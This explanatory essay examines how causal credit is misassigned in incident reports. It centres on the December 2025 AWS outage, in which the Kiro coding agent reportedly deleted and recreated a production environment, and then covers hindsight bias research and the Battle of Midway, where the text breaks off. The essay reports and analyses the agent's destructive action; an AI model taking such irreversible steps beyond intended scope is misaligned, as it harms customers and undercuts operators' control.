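# How causal credit gets misassigned in reports of AI safety successes and failures

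## What it means to credit or blame a cause, with a cloud outage as the example

Causal credit is the share of praise or blame for an outcome that a report gives to one mechanism, person or decision. People assign it after incidents, in which an AI system played some part in real harm or disruption; after near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not; and after successes, as when a developer changes a model's training and the model stops misbehaving. The first story (the causal explanation that spreads before anyone has examined the main evidence) usually gives a single cause. Philosophers and computer scientists have fairly exact ideas about what makes something a cause, and to what degree. A small outage at Amazon in December 2025 is a good case for applying these ideas, because the two sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest.

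### The outage and the two accounts of it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, has a service called Cost Explorer that customers use to track their cloud spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The failure became public two months later, when the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it had lasted 13 hours and had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, with little or no human approval of each step. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning roughly the software and settings on which a service runs.

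The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the rest of the newspaper's account. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The word "foreseeable" deserves some caution because the employee used it after the outages, and hindsight bias makes known outcomes look more predictable than they were.

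Amazon attributed the outage to "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports. In a public rebuttal on 20 February 2026, Amazon traced the fault to a "misconfigured role" (a role is a bundle of permissions that a person or program takes on) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the event was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because the engineer had broader permissions than expected and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

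Amazon also said that it now requires peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems customers use, and that it has given staff more training. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon, in its rebuttal, had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment. A few days later, a column reposted as longform.social's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026) reported that AWS had now confirmed the deletion. The column does not quote the confirmation, but it does quote a spokesperson as saying of the engineer, "They thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had." AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked the engineer or how the engineer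 had replied.

The newspaper's sources also described a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. So there was a second event, and the dispute is over which division it happened in. Retellings introduced new errors within days. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, placed both outages in December, while other summaries spread them over recent months. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* attributed both to Kiro, while The Decoder's summary linked the second to a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

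### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The loose permissions pass this test, because with a correctly limited role, Kiro's attempt to delete the environment would have failed and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. The deletion passes too. Without it, the engineer would still have had more access than anyone realised, but nobody would have used it and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. The missing second approval probably also passes, assuming a reviewer would have rejected the plan.

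Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, writes this kind of case as an equation. Suppose a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. Give each variable the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The fire then takes the minimum of the two values, so that setting either one to 0 puts out the fire. The outage seems to have had the same structure:

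$$\text{outage} = \min(\text{loose role},\ \text{deletion},\ \text{no second check})$$

On the day of the outage, all three variables had the value 1. The outage needed both the role and the agent, just as the fire in the wet forest needed both the lightning and the match. "User error, not AI error" is therefore a false choice, as is a headline blaming only the AI tool.

Amazon plays down the deletion, but its own explanation depends on it. A faulty role can have caused the outage only if a correct role would have stopped the deletion. Halpern makes a related point: his definition determines only whether A is a cause of B in a given model, so in a model with no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause of anyone's lung cancer. He counts this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. A public statement that describes the permissions but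 omits the deletion amounts to a model with a missing variable.

The argument that any tool could have caused the same fault is very likely true, but it concerns the kinds of event that the role made possible, and the dispute is about one event on one day. A careless script or a tired engineer could have wrecked the environment through the same role. Gizmodo rightly replied that a person could have made the same error but didn't. To turn the possibility into a rival explanation (another account of the cause that fits the same facts and predicts something different under test), Amazon would have to show that someone or something else would have deleted the environment in mid-December if Kiro had not, which it has never suggested.

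Amazon's claim can be read more charitably. Whether the outage would have happened without Kiro depends on what takes Kiro's place. If nothing does, there is no outage. If a careful engineer with the same task and the same role does, there is probably no outage either, since few people would fix a running service by deleting what it runs on. If the replacement is a script written to rebuild the environment, the outage still happens. Perhaps Amazon means that the script is the fair comparison, so that the deletion mattered but the fact that an AI model chose it did not. That would be a real causal claim, and "coincidence" would be a reasonable word for it. It would also need evidence about the task and about what people in that role ordinarily do, and Amazon has published none.

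The argument does support the conclusion that removing Kiro and leaving the role unchanged would have been a poor way to prevent another outage, if many tools could do the same damage through the same role.

### When several factors would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a forest is so dry that lightning or a match alone would set it on fire, and both occur, then removing either one would not prevent the fire. Neither passes the test, so according to the test the fire has no cause.

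*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an election that Mr B wins against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by the but-for test nobody's vote caused the victory. Another example in the paper, taken from the philosophical literature, is harder. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so by the same test her throw did not break the bottle, which is absurd.

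In earlier work, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing some of the other facts to change before applying it. A vote in the 11–0 election counts as a cause because it would have decided the result if five of the other voters had gone the other way. Suzy's throw counts because, if Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if she does. A further condition keeps the definition from counting too many things as causes. It rules out Billy's throw, provided the model records whether each rock hit the bottle as well as who threw. If Suzy's throw is removed while Billy's throw and the fact that his rock never hit are kept, the bottle stays whole. Billy's throw is not a cause because it could break the bottle only if his rock hit, which did not actually happen.

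Counting the changes gives a measure of how much of a cause something was. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a factor for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause gets 0.

Suppose Mr B wins by 6 votes to 5. Any one of his six voters could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five other votes must change, making the count 6–5, before any one voter could reverse the result. N is then 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501. Suzy's degree is 1/2, because one change, to Billy's throw, is needed before the bottle's breaking depends on hers. Billy's degree is 0.

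These degrees of responsibility need not sum to one, so giving one factor more need not take any away from another. The degrees of the six winning voters at 6–5 add up to 6, those of the eleven at 11–0 add up to 11/6, a little under 2, and Suzy's and Billy's add up to 1/2. People who argue about whether the user or the AI was at fault tend to assume that more responsibility for one means less for the other. But in the three-factor equation for the outage, the role, the deletion and the missing check each have degree 1.

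The any-tool argument would be stronger if a real backup cause had been on its way. If a colleague had sent the same deletion command by hand a moment after Kiro did, the formula would halve Kiro's degree of responsibility to 1/2, the same as Suzy's, but would not remove it. A backup cause that was merely possible doesn't reduce Kiro's responsibility at all.

### Why people name one cause among many

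If three factors tie at 1, the formula cannot explain why Amazon named one of them and headline writers another. It does capture something about how people judge, though. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social-science research on explanation, notes that people tend to prefer as an explanation the event they hold more responsible. It describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game and participants judged how responsible each member was for the group's result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than either a plain but-for model or a model that scored each player by how far their count was from the true number. When factors tie, several other things affect which one people name in practice.

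Psychologists have long known that the causes people name depend partly on what is normal or typical. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but nobody blames the oxygen, because it is always there. Halpern's formal treatment puts such things in the background and adds a refinement for normality. In the AWS case, people correctly saw different factors as unusual because they had different ideas of what was normal. Someone who manages access controls sees agents and scripts run commands all day, so an engineer with unexpectedly broad permissions stands out. To a newspaper reader in early 2026, excessive permissions were routine, and an AI agent that deleted a live environment was news.

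People also tend to pick out as the cause whatever someone can fix. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, and that "AI or not" such access needs peer review. Amazon's remedy was likewise to make review compulsory. This is sensible engineering, but a remedy is weak evidence about the cause, since blocking any one of several necessary factors prevents a repeat. A careful company would add compulsory review whichever explanation were true. The Decoder suggested that the new safeguards sit uneasily with the claim of simple user error, and they do to the extent that they show Amazon could have required review earlier. That makes "user" a narrow word for an error that also involved whoever set up the role and whoever decided that one person's approval was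 enough.

Business of Tech (2026), a trade publication for IT service firms, called the "user error" defence "a liability template" that every seller of AI agents will use, because outsiders can hardly disprove it without internal logs. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon has a particular interest because it sells agentic tools to the same customers who read about the outage. According to Engadget, management had also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro. The newspaper's sources may have had interests as well. Business of Tech mentions reports that about 1,500 Amazon engineers were pressing to use Anthropic's competing product, Claude Code, and people who dislike a tool they have been told to use may be quick to blame it. Such motives are a reason to check both accounts, but they don't show that either is false.

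Headlines and database fields then record only one cause. CRN's headline, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, gave Amazon's account, while Engadget's had given the opposite one. The written description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is more careful, giving both accounts and marking each as reported. But on the same page, an automatic classifier entered "AI" in the field for the entity, if any, presented as the main cause of the risk. Anyone who counts incidents by that field will attribute this one to AI and leave out Amazon's account.

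Amazon did the same again within weeks, after the Financial Times reported in March 2026 on a run of outages at its retail website. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. The incident therefore has at least four candidate causes: the outdated wiki, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the weak containment. If the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the tool's inference passes the but-for test, and Amazon was wrong to call the cause "unrelated to AI".

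The wider dispute about those outages is harder to judge. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the newspaper's finding that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The deletion could equally have been concealment or the correction of a draft. Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its claims.

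### Cause is not yet blame

Something can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, perhaps with degree of responsibility 1, but blame may be out of place if the doctor didn't know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They therefore define degree of blame as a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the person thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with the live rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

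The same distinction applies to the AWS engineer. If the spokesperson is right, the engineer believed that the role was too narrow to do serious damage. Suppose the engineer put the chance that it could delete a live environment at one in a hundred. Approving Kiro's work would then carry a degree of blame of about 1/100, even though the loose role and the deletion each had degree of responsibility 1 for what followed. Lawyers often ask instead what a person should have known, and an engineer with production access should perhaps have checked. By that standard, the degree of blame would be higher, both for the engineer and for whoever configured the role. The term "user error" blurs the distinction because it blames a person while appearing only to identify a cause.

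Even the degree of blame is not a moral judgement. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which seem necessary for answering moral questions. Legal liability depends on still other factors, such as contracts and duties of care. A company can owe compensation for a fault that nobody in it could have foreseen.

### What evidence could decide between the accounts

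A transcript is the record of an AI model's messages, tool use and, where kept, written reasoning. The transcript from the December outage would settle most of the open questions about it. If Kiro asked in plain words for permission to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, then a human decision was also a necessary factor, and "user error" becomes a much better description. If Kiro asked something vaguer, or someone had configured it not to ask, the agent's own choice matters more. The longform.social columnist guessed that a vague request was more likely. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, according to The Decoder, but has not published a reconstruction, which is a later account built from logs, timings, documents and tests. The Stack counted only about one full public post-mortem a year from AWS.

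A transcript would not show whether agents cause more outages than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing error rates would be a fair test if it accounted for confounders, which are other factors that varied along with the suspected cause and could explain the result. Teams that hand work to an agent may also be the teams that skip review, as both engineers in the newspaper's account did, so a higher error rate among them might come from the missing review. If engineers give agents only the easy jobs, the comparison can also make agents look more reliable than they are.

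The direct way to separate such factors is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one factor to see whether the outcome changes. Engineers can't rerun the December outage, but they can build a copy of the environment and give an agent the same task many times, varying the breadth of its role, the wording of the request and the presence of a reviewer. Human engineers can do the same task for comparison. This would be an evaluation, a staged test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The same method can divide the credit for a success among several safeguards that a developer introduced together. However, the copy may differ from the real event in ways that matter. For example, the model may not treat the situation as real.

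## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of cause

People who weigh the evidence about an incident almost always know how it ended, and psychologists have found that this knowledge changes how they interpret the evidence. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result, when the fair standard is what the decision-maker knew at the time. Either bias can lead people to misassign causal credit. For example, if an outage looks predictable afterwards, whoever failed to prevent it looks careless, and carelessness then seems like a convincing cause.

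### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, each student read a description of about 150 words of an obscure event whose outcome they were unlikely to know. One passage, from a history book, described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

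Fischhoff offered four possible outcomes for each event. For the war they were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage plus one more sentence, which gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Only one outcome could be true, so three of these four groups learned something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the war, from groups of 20 students each:

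| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every ending looked likelier to the students who believed in it. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events, and the reported outcome gained in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. He also expressed the change in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a British victory the odds grew by a factor of

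$$\frac{57.2/42.8}{33.8/66.2} \approx 2.6$$

The average factor was just under 2, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2 per cent of students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 per cent.

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of the passage's twelve statements was to the way the war ended, and these ratings too depended on which ending they believed. In a Hebrew-speaking class, the statement about the British officers' hard-won caution scored 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. The remark that the campaign "was not glorious" showed the opposite pattern, scoring 4.61 among students who believed that the British had won and 5.89 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had.

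### Why the change in relevance matters most

For causal explanations, the change in which facts seem relevant matters more than the change in how probable the outcome seems, because anyone explaining an event has to pick a few facts out of many. A reader who believes the British won can cite the officers' new caution, and a reader who believes the Gurkhas won can cite the inglorious start and the unfamiliar mountains. The distortion occurs when the reader chooses which facts count. Both explanations use only statements from the passage, so checking them against it would not show which one explains an event that never happened.

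Fischhoff suggests that people combine an outcome with everything else they know about an event so quickly and easily that they don't notice. He compares reasoning backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost.

Hindsight bias is stronger for events with a straightforward causal explanation than for ambiguous ones, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012). A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation for it. Roese and Vohs relay an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but when they look back, they fix on the one outcome that occurred and often settle on a single cause for it. The neatness of a first explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is true, and it probably makes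 rival explanations harder to think of.

### When it is reasonable to learn from an outcome

Fischhoff acknowledges that some of the shift in his table could be ordinary learning. A person who has seen the Gurkhas win two out of four wars exactly like this one, and then hears that they won a fifth, should raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50 per cent (three wins in five would make it 60). That person may also reasonably conclude that the climate hurt the British more than it had seemed to. A student who knew little about colonial wars might have treated the reported outcome as the same kind of information.

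Fischhoff's other two experiments largely answer this objection, because they asked how someone who didn't know the ending would judge the events. In one, 80 students read the passages with an ending and had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Someone who had merely learned from the ending should have given a lower figure to this question. But the students still put the reported outcome 9.2 points above the estimates of people who hadn't known it. The gap was 10.8 points when students weren't asked to ignore the ending, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other experiment, 94 students guessed how fellow students without the ending had answered, and the ending still added 8.7 points. The relevance ratings showed the same pattern. Students who tried to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway.

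According to Roese and Vohs, learning from an outcome is sensible when it guides present and future action, but it becomes an error when people use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier. After Kiro deleted a live environment, engineers had good reason to consider such deletions more likely than they had before. But the claim that Amazon's outages were "entirely foreseeable" concerns what people could have seen beforehand, so the best support for it would be something from before the outages, such as a written warning or a record of earlier close calls.

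### Judging decisions by their results

Hindsight bias makes a bad result seem to have been likely, so the decision that led to it seems reckless. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether results also sway people who know the exact risks. In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The same decision scored an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

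The students rated both versions, which were far apart in the questionnaire, but many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. They gave equal ratings in 46 per cent of the matched pairs, rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent, and rated the failed version higher in 9 per cent. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias. Four students said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

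A reader might still suspect that the physician knew something about the patient that the students did not. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the scores even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a preregistered replication of the first experiment, with 692 people instead of the original 20, which also found that outcomes affected how people judged decisions.

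Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If an investigator cannot find out what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad, and it is more useful when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. The bias is giving weight to the outcome despite already having all the information the decision-maker had.

The best-known study of how knowing the outcome affects experts' judgements is *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random between two sets, and 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate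 or impossible to judge. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers were significantly harsher when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Those effects are large, given that the anaesthetist in the case could not have known the detail in advance. Part of the shift may be reasonable inference, since case summaries are incomplete and a permanent injury could be evidence of a mistake that was left out. But the reviewing anaesthetists were rating the care described to them, and Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel shows that people shift their ratings even when the outcome can't be evidence of anything left out.

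A more recent experiment found much smaller effects. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, recruited 212 people through social media, including 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three hospital incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose) and the findings of an investigation into each. The events and contributing factors stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a five-point scale, the average rating of how responsible the staff were for causing the incident rose from 2.99 with little or no harm to 3.25 with a death. Out of more than 800 choices for each outcome, participants chose punitive recommendations 42 times when there was little or no harm and 67 times when the patient died.

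The outcome may have affected participants less than it affected the anaesthetists because the findings already gave them a list of contributing factors, so they had less to fill in for themselves. The experts in patient safety blamed staff less than the public did, but the outcome affected them too. 10 of the 41 chose a punitive recommendation after a death, and 6 after little or no harm. Ratings of how avoidable the incidents were stayed at about 4 out of 5 whatever happened to the patient.

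### How near misses come to look like proof of safety

Outcome bias should lead people to judge whoever was in charge of a near miss too favourably. The bypass patient who lived had faced the same 8 per cent risk as the one who died, but his survival alone raised his physician's rating by almost a full point. If the people responsible for a risky system make the same mistake, they will take each lucky escape as a sign that their precautions work. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have argued that people in organisations often count near misses as successes.

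A near miss can be evidence of safety. If a barrier stopped the accident, the barrier deserves credit, and people are right to trust it a little more afterwards. If only chance prevented the accident, the barrier was missing or had already failed. The outcome is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an investigation.

People seem less eager to investigate when nobody gets hurt. Participants in the experiment by Lea and colleagues rated the importance of an investigation at 4.73 out of 5 after a death, 4.48 after severe harm and 4.09 after little or no harm. All three ratings are high, but only chance separated the three versions, and the hospital could have learned as much from investigating any of them. Some jurisdictions require investigations only for incidents with more serious harm, which leaves researchers with few well-documented cases in which the same faults did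 no damage.

### The worker and the tyre

Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) point out in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* that companies respond to the causes an analyst names, whether or not they are the actual causes. Analysts also bring their own expectations to an investigation, apart from any effect of knowing the outcome.

MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, gave professional investigators and undergraduates a summary of a workplace incident that implicated a worker and a tyre equally. Both groups tended to attribute more of the cause to the worker. When MacLean and Dror combined their results with those of two earlier studies that had used the same summary, this tendency was 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among lay participants. The professionals were confident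 in their conclusions and believed they had been objective.

One defence of the professionals is that they may have seen many incidents in which a worker was at fault, and people should lean towards the more common explanation when the evidence is evenly balanced. But their impression of what is common comes from earlier investigations, by themselves and by colleagues who share their habit of blaming workers. If investigators have been over-blaming workers for years, the record will seem to justify that habit.

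An earlier experiment with the same incident shows how such expectations persist despite new evidence. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) first showed each participant a safety report, irrelevant to the incident, in which either the worker or the tyre had a poor record. Undergraduates who read about the unsafe worker initially attributed 58 per cent of the cause to him and 32 per cent to the tyre. Those who read about the unsafe tyre initially attributed 43 per cent to the worker and 48 per cent to the tyre.

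All participants then received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing to the worker and one to the tyre. They rated both as slightly supporting the cause they already favoured. The 39 professional investigators in the study did the same, and by the end they assigned on average 51 per cent of the cause to the worker and 28 per cent to the tyre. Most participants in the undergraduate experiment reported that the irrelevant safety report had influenced them, and on the whole they thought it had helped.

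### Reconstructing what people knew at the time

In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) describes three ways hindsight gets into official accident reports. He illustrates each with American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

Investigators can collect scattered remarks and arrange them into a theme. The Cali report attributed the crew's errors to their hurry to land, citing among other evidence the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent", made ten minutes before the crew accepted a change of runway. Dekker replies that the fragments came from more than half an hour of flight, that each had its own reasons, and that the investigators had supplied the connection between them. Investigators can also list the points at which the crew could have escaped, such as refusing the new runway, as if the crew had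 faced a clear choice at each one. They can also judge the crew against rules and instruments that turned out to matter. The aircraft's manufacturer listed the displays that would have shown the crew that they were turning left. Dekker answers that information can be physically available without being noticeable to someone busy with several other tasks.

Dekker's complaint does not necessarily rule out the but-for test, although the test also relies on what would have happened otherwise. It may be true that the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had refused the runway, and if so, accepting the runway was a cause. But a report that stops there blames the decision without explaining why an experienced crew made it.

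Dekker's alternative starts from what he calls local rationality, the principle that what people do makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and attention. He recommends that investigators first write down the sequence of events in the everyday language of the people who do the work, dividing a long sequence into episodes. For each episode, they establish what the equipment was doing and what information it displayed. Then they ask what people were likely to have noticed, given what they were trying to do. Only at the end do they introduce psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness", linking each to specific evidence so that others can follow and dispute the reasoning.

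Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and treats choosing a cause as more a psychological and social process than a logical one. He argues that accidents frighten people, who find relief in an explanation and tend to stop searching once they have one they can accept. He also doubts that anyone can reason reliably backwards from an accident in a complex system, because accidents often arise when ordinary variations in everyday work happen to combine. His account of why investigations stop is plausible, but his doubt about reasoning backwards is too broad. Investigators can use flight recorder data to rule out an engine failure, however comforting that explanation would have been.

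Jonas Lundberg, Hollnagel and a colleague summed up a related problem as "what you look for is what you find". Every method of investigation rests on some idea of how accidents happen, and that idea limits the causes an investigator can find. An investigator with a checklist of operator errors will find operator errors, much as smoking cannot be a cause in a model with no variable for it. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant is a possible example. In 1986, the year of the explosion, an international advisory group mainly blamed the operators' errors and rule violations. In 1992, the same group gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods. But it also had new information by then, so the change shows the danger of an early verdict more clearly than the influence of a method.

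These arguments can be abused. Dekker's principle of local rationality holds that people would not have acted as they did if it had not made sense to them. This applies to everyone, including a manager who ignored a warning because fixing the fault would have cost money. If a report explains every action by its circumstances and names no errors, the people with the most power over those circumstances may benefit most. The principle is also hard to refute, because anything a person did counts as having made sense to them. It works better as an instruction to find out what someone knew than as a finding about whether they acted well.

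Blaming individuals can protect the powerful just as effectively. MacLean and Dror warn that a tendency to blame human error may relieve companies of responsibility and liability. Dekker gives the example of a military helicopter that crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing all 29 people on board. The official inquiry found the dead pilots guilty of gross negligence. According to a newspaper report he quotes, it did not look seriously into 160 reported cases of computerised helicopters moving their flight controls without a command. The inquiry could still have blamed the pilots after investigating those cases, but its verdict would have been more credible.

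### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps. In Fischhoff's experiments, the instruction reduced the 10.8-point effect of knowing the outcome by only about two points. Experience doesn't reliably help either. Experts in patient safety blamed staff less than other people did, but professional workplace investigators were more inclined than undergraduates to see the worker as the cause.

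Training has produced mixed results. MacLean gave some participants "tunnel vision education", a lesson on how early beliefs narrow an investigation, followed by a quiz. Without the lesson, professionals who had read about the unsafe worker attributed far more of the cause to him than to the tyre. Professionals who took the lesson did not attribute significantly more to either one, and they attributed 33 per cent to other factors, compared with 19 per cent among those without the lesson. However, some of these groups were very small, with as few as six people.

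The lesson backfired for undergraduates who had read about the unsafe tyre. Readers of that report divided the cause about equally between the worker and the tyre when they had not had the lesson, but those who had been given it corrected for the report and blamed the worker too much. They had adjusted for the bias they knew about but not for the ordinary readiness to blame a person. Undergraduates who had read about the unsafe worker also corrected for their report and ended up fairly balanced. The lesson made people ask for more information, and it made the professionals who had read about the unsafe worker much less sure of their conclusions, but it did not lead students or professionals to suggest more possible causes.

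A more promising remedy is to have people work out other explanations, for instance by writing down how the same facts could have led to a different result. Roese and Vohs conclude that encouraging people to consider alternative causes of an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. This fits the failure of the lesson on tunnel vision, which made people aware of the problem but gave them no rival explanations to weigh. The exercise has to be about other causes, though. Dekker argues that listing things the crew could have done differently strengthens hindsight bias, presumably because it keeps the same story and adds more crew errors to it.

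The other approach is to keep the outcome from the reviewer. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't, and it advises hospitals to withhold the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. PSNet recommends this remedy but does not test it. Still, it avoids asking reviewers to forget the outcome, which Fischhoff's students could not do. It suits the review of a single decision better than the investigation of a whole accident, since crash investigators already know there was a crash. They can still give a colleague the record only up to a disputed decision and ask what the colleague would have done.

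## The Battle of Midway: how a victory was credited to the wrong events

At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Japan lost four aircraft carriers and the United States lost one. For about half a century, most books in English credited the American victory to a lucky few minutes, the sacrifice of the American torpedo squadrons and a late Japanese scout plane. Researchers who compared that account with Japanese flight records found that it was wrong about the lucky minutes and the scout plane, and only partly right about the torpedo squadrons.

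### The morning of 4 June 1942

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, planned to attack Midway, a small American-held atoll about 1,100 miles northwest of Hawaii. He hoped to draw the remaining American carriers into battle and destroy them. American codebreakers worked out the plan, and three carriers (Enterprise, Hornet and Yorktown) were waiting when the Japanese arrived. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo led the four Japanese carriers, Akagi (his flagship), Kaga, Soryu and Hiryu. At dawn he sent half his planes to attack the atoll and kept the other half in reserve, armed to attack ships.

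| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:30 | The Japanese carriers launch 108 planes against Midway |
| Just after 7:00 | Ten bombers from Midway attack the carriers with torpedoes |
| 7:15 | Nagumo orders crews to rearm the reserve planes for a second strike on Midway |
| 7:28 | A scout plane from the cruiser Tone reports ten American ships |
| 8:00–8:20 | More bombers from Midway attack |
| 8:20 | The scout reports an American carrier |
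| 8:37 to about 9:10 | The planes that attacked Midway land |
| 9:18 | Hornet's torpedo squadron comes into view |
| 9:40 | Enterprise's torpedo squadron comes into view |
| 10:10 | Yorktown's torpedo squadron comes into view |
| 10:20–10:25 | Dive-bombers from Enterprise and Yorktown attack |

American dive-bombers left Akagi, Kaga and Soryu burning within about five minutes. Dive-bombers later destroyed Hiryu too, but only after its aircraft had crippled Yorktown.

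### The inherited story

In the standard account, at 10:25 the Japanese flight decks were crowded with armed and fuelled planes, minutes from taking off to attack the American carriers. The dive-bombers got through because the torpedo squadrons had drawn the defending fighters down to sea level. Tone's scout plane had taken off half an hour late, so Nagumo learned of the American ships too late to strike first.

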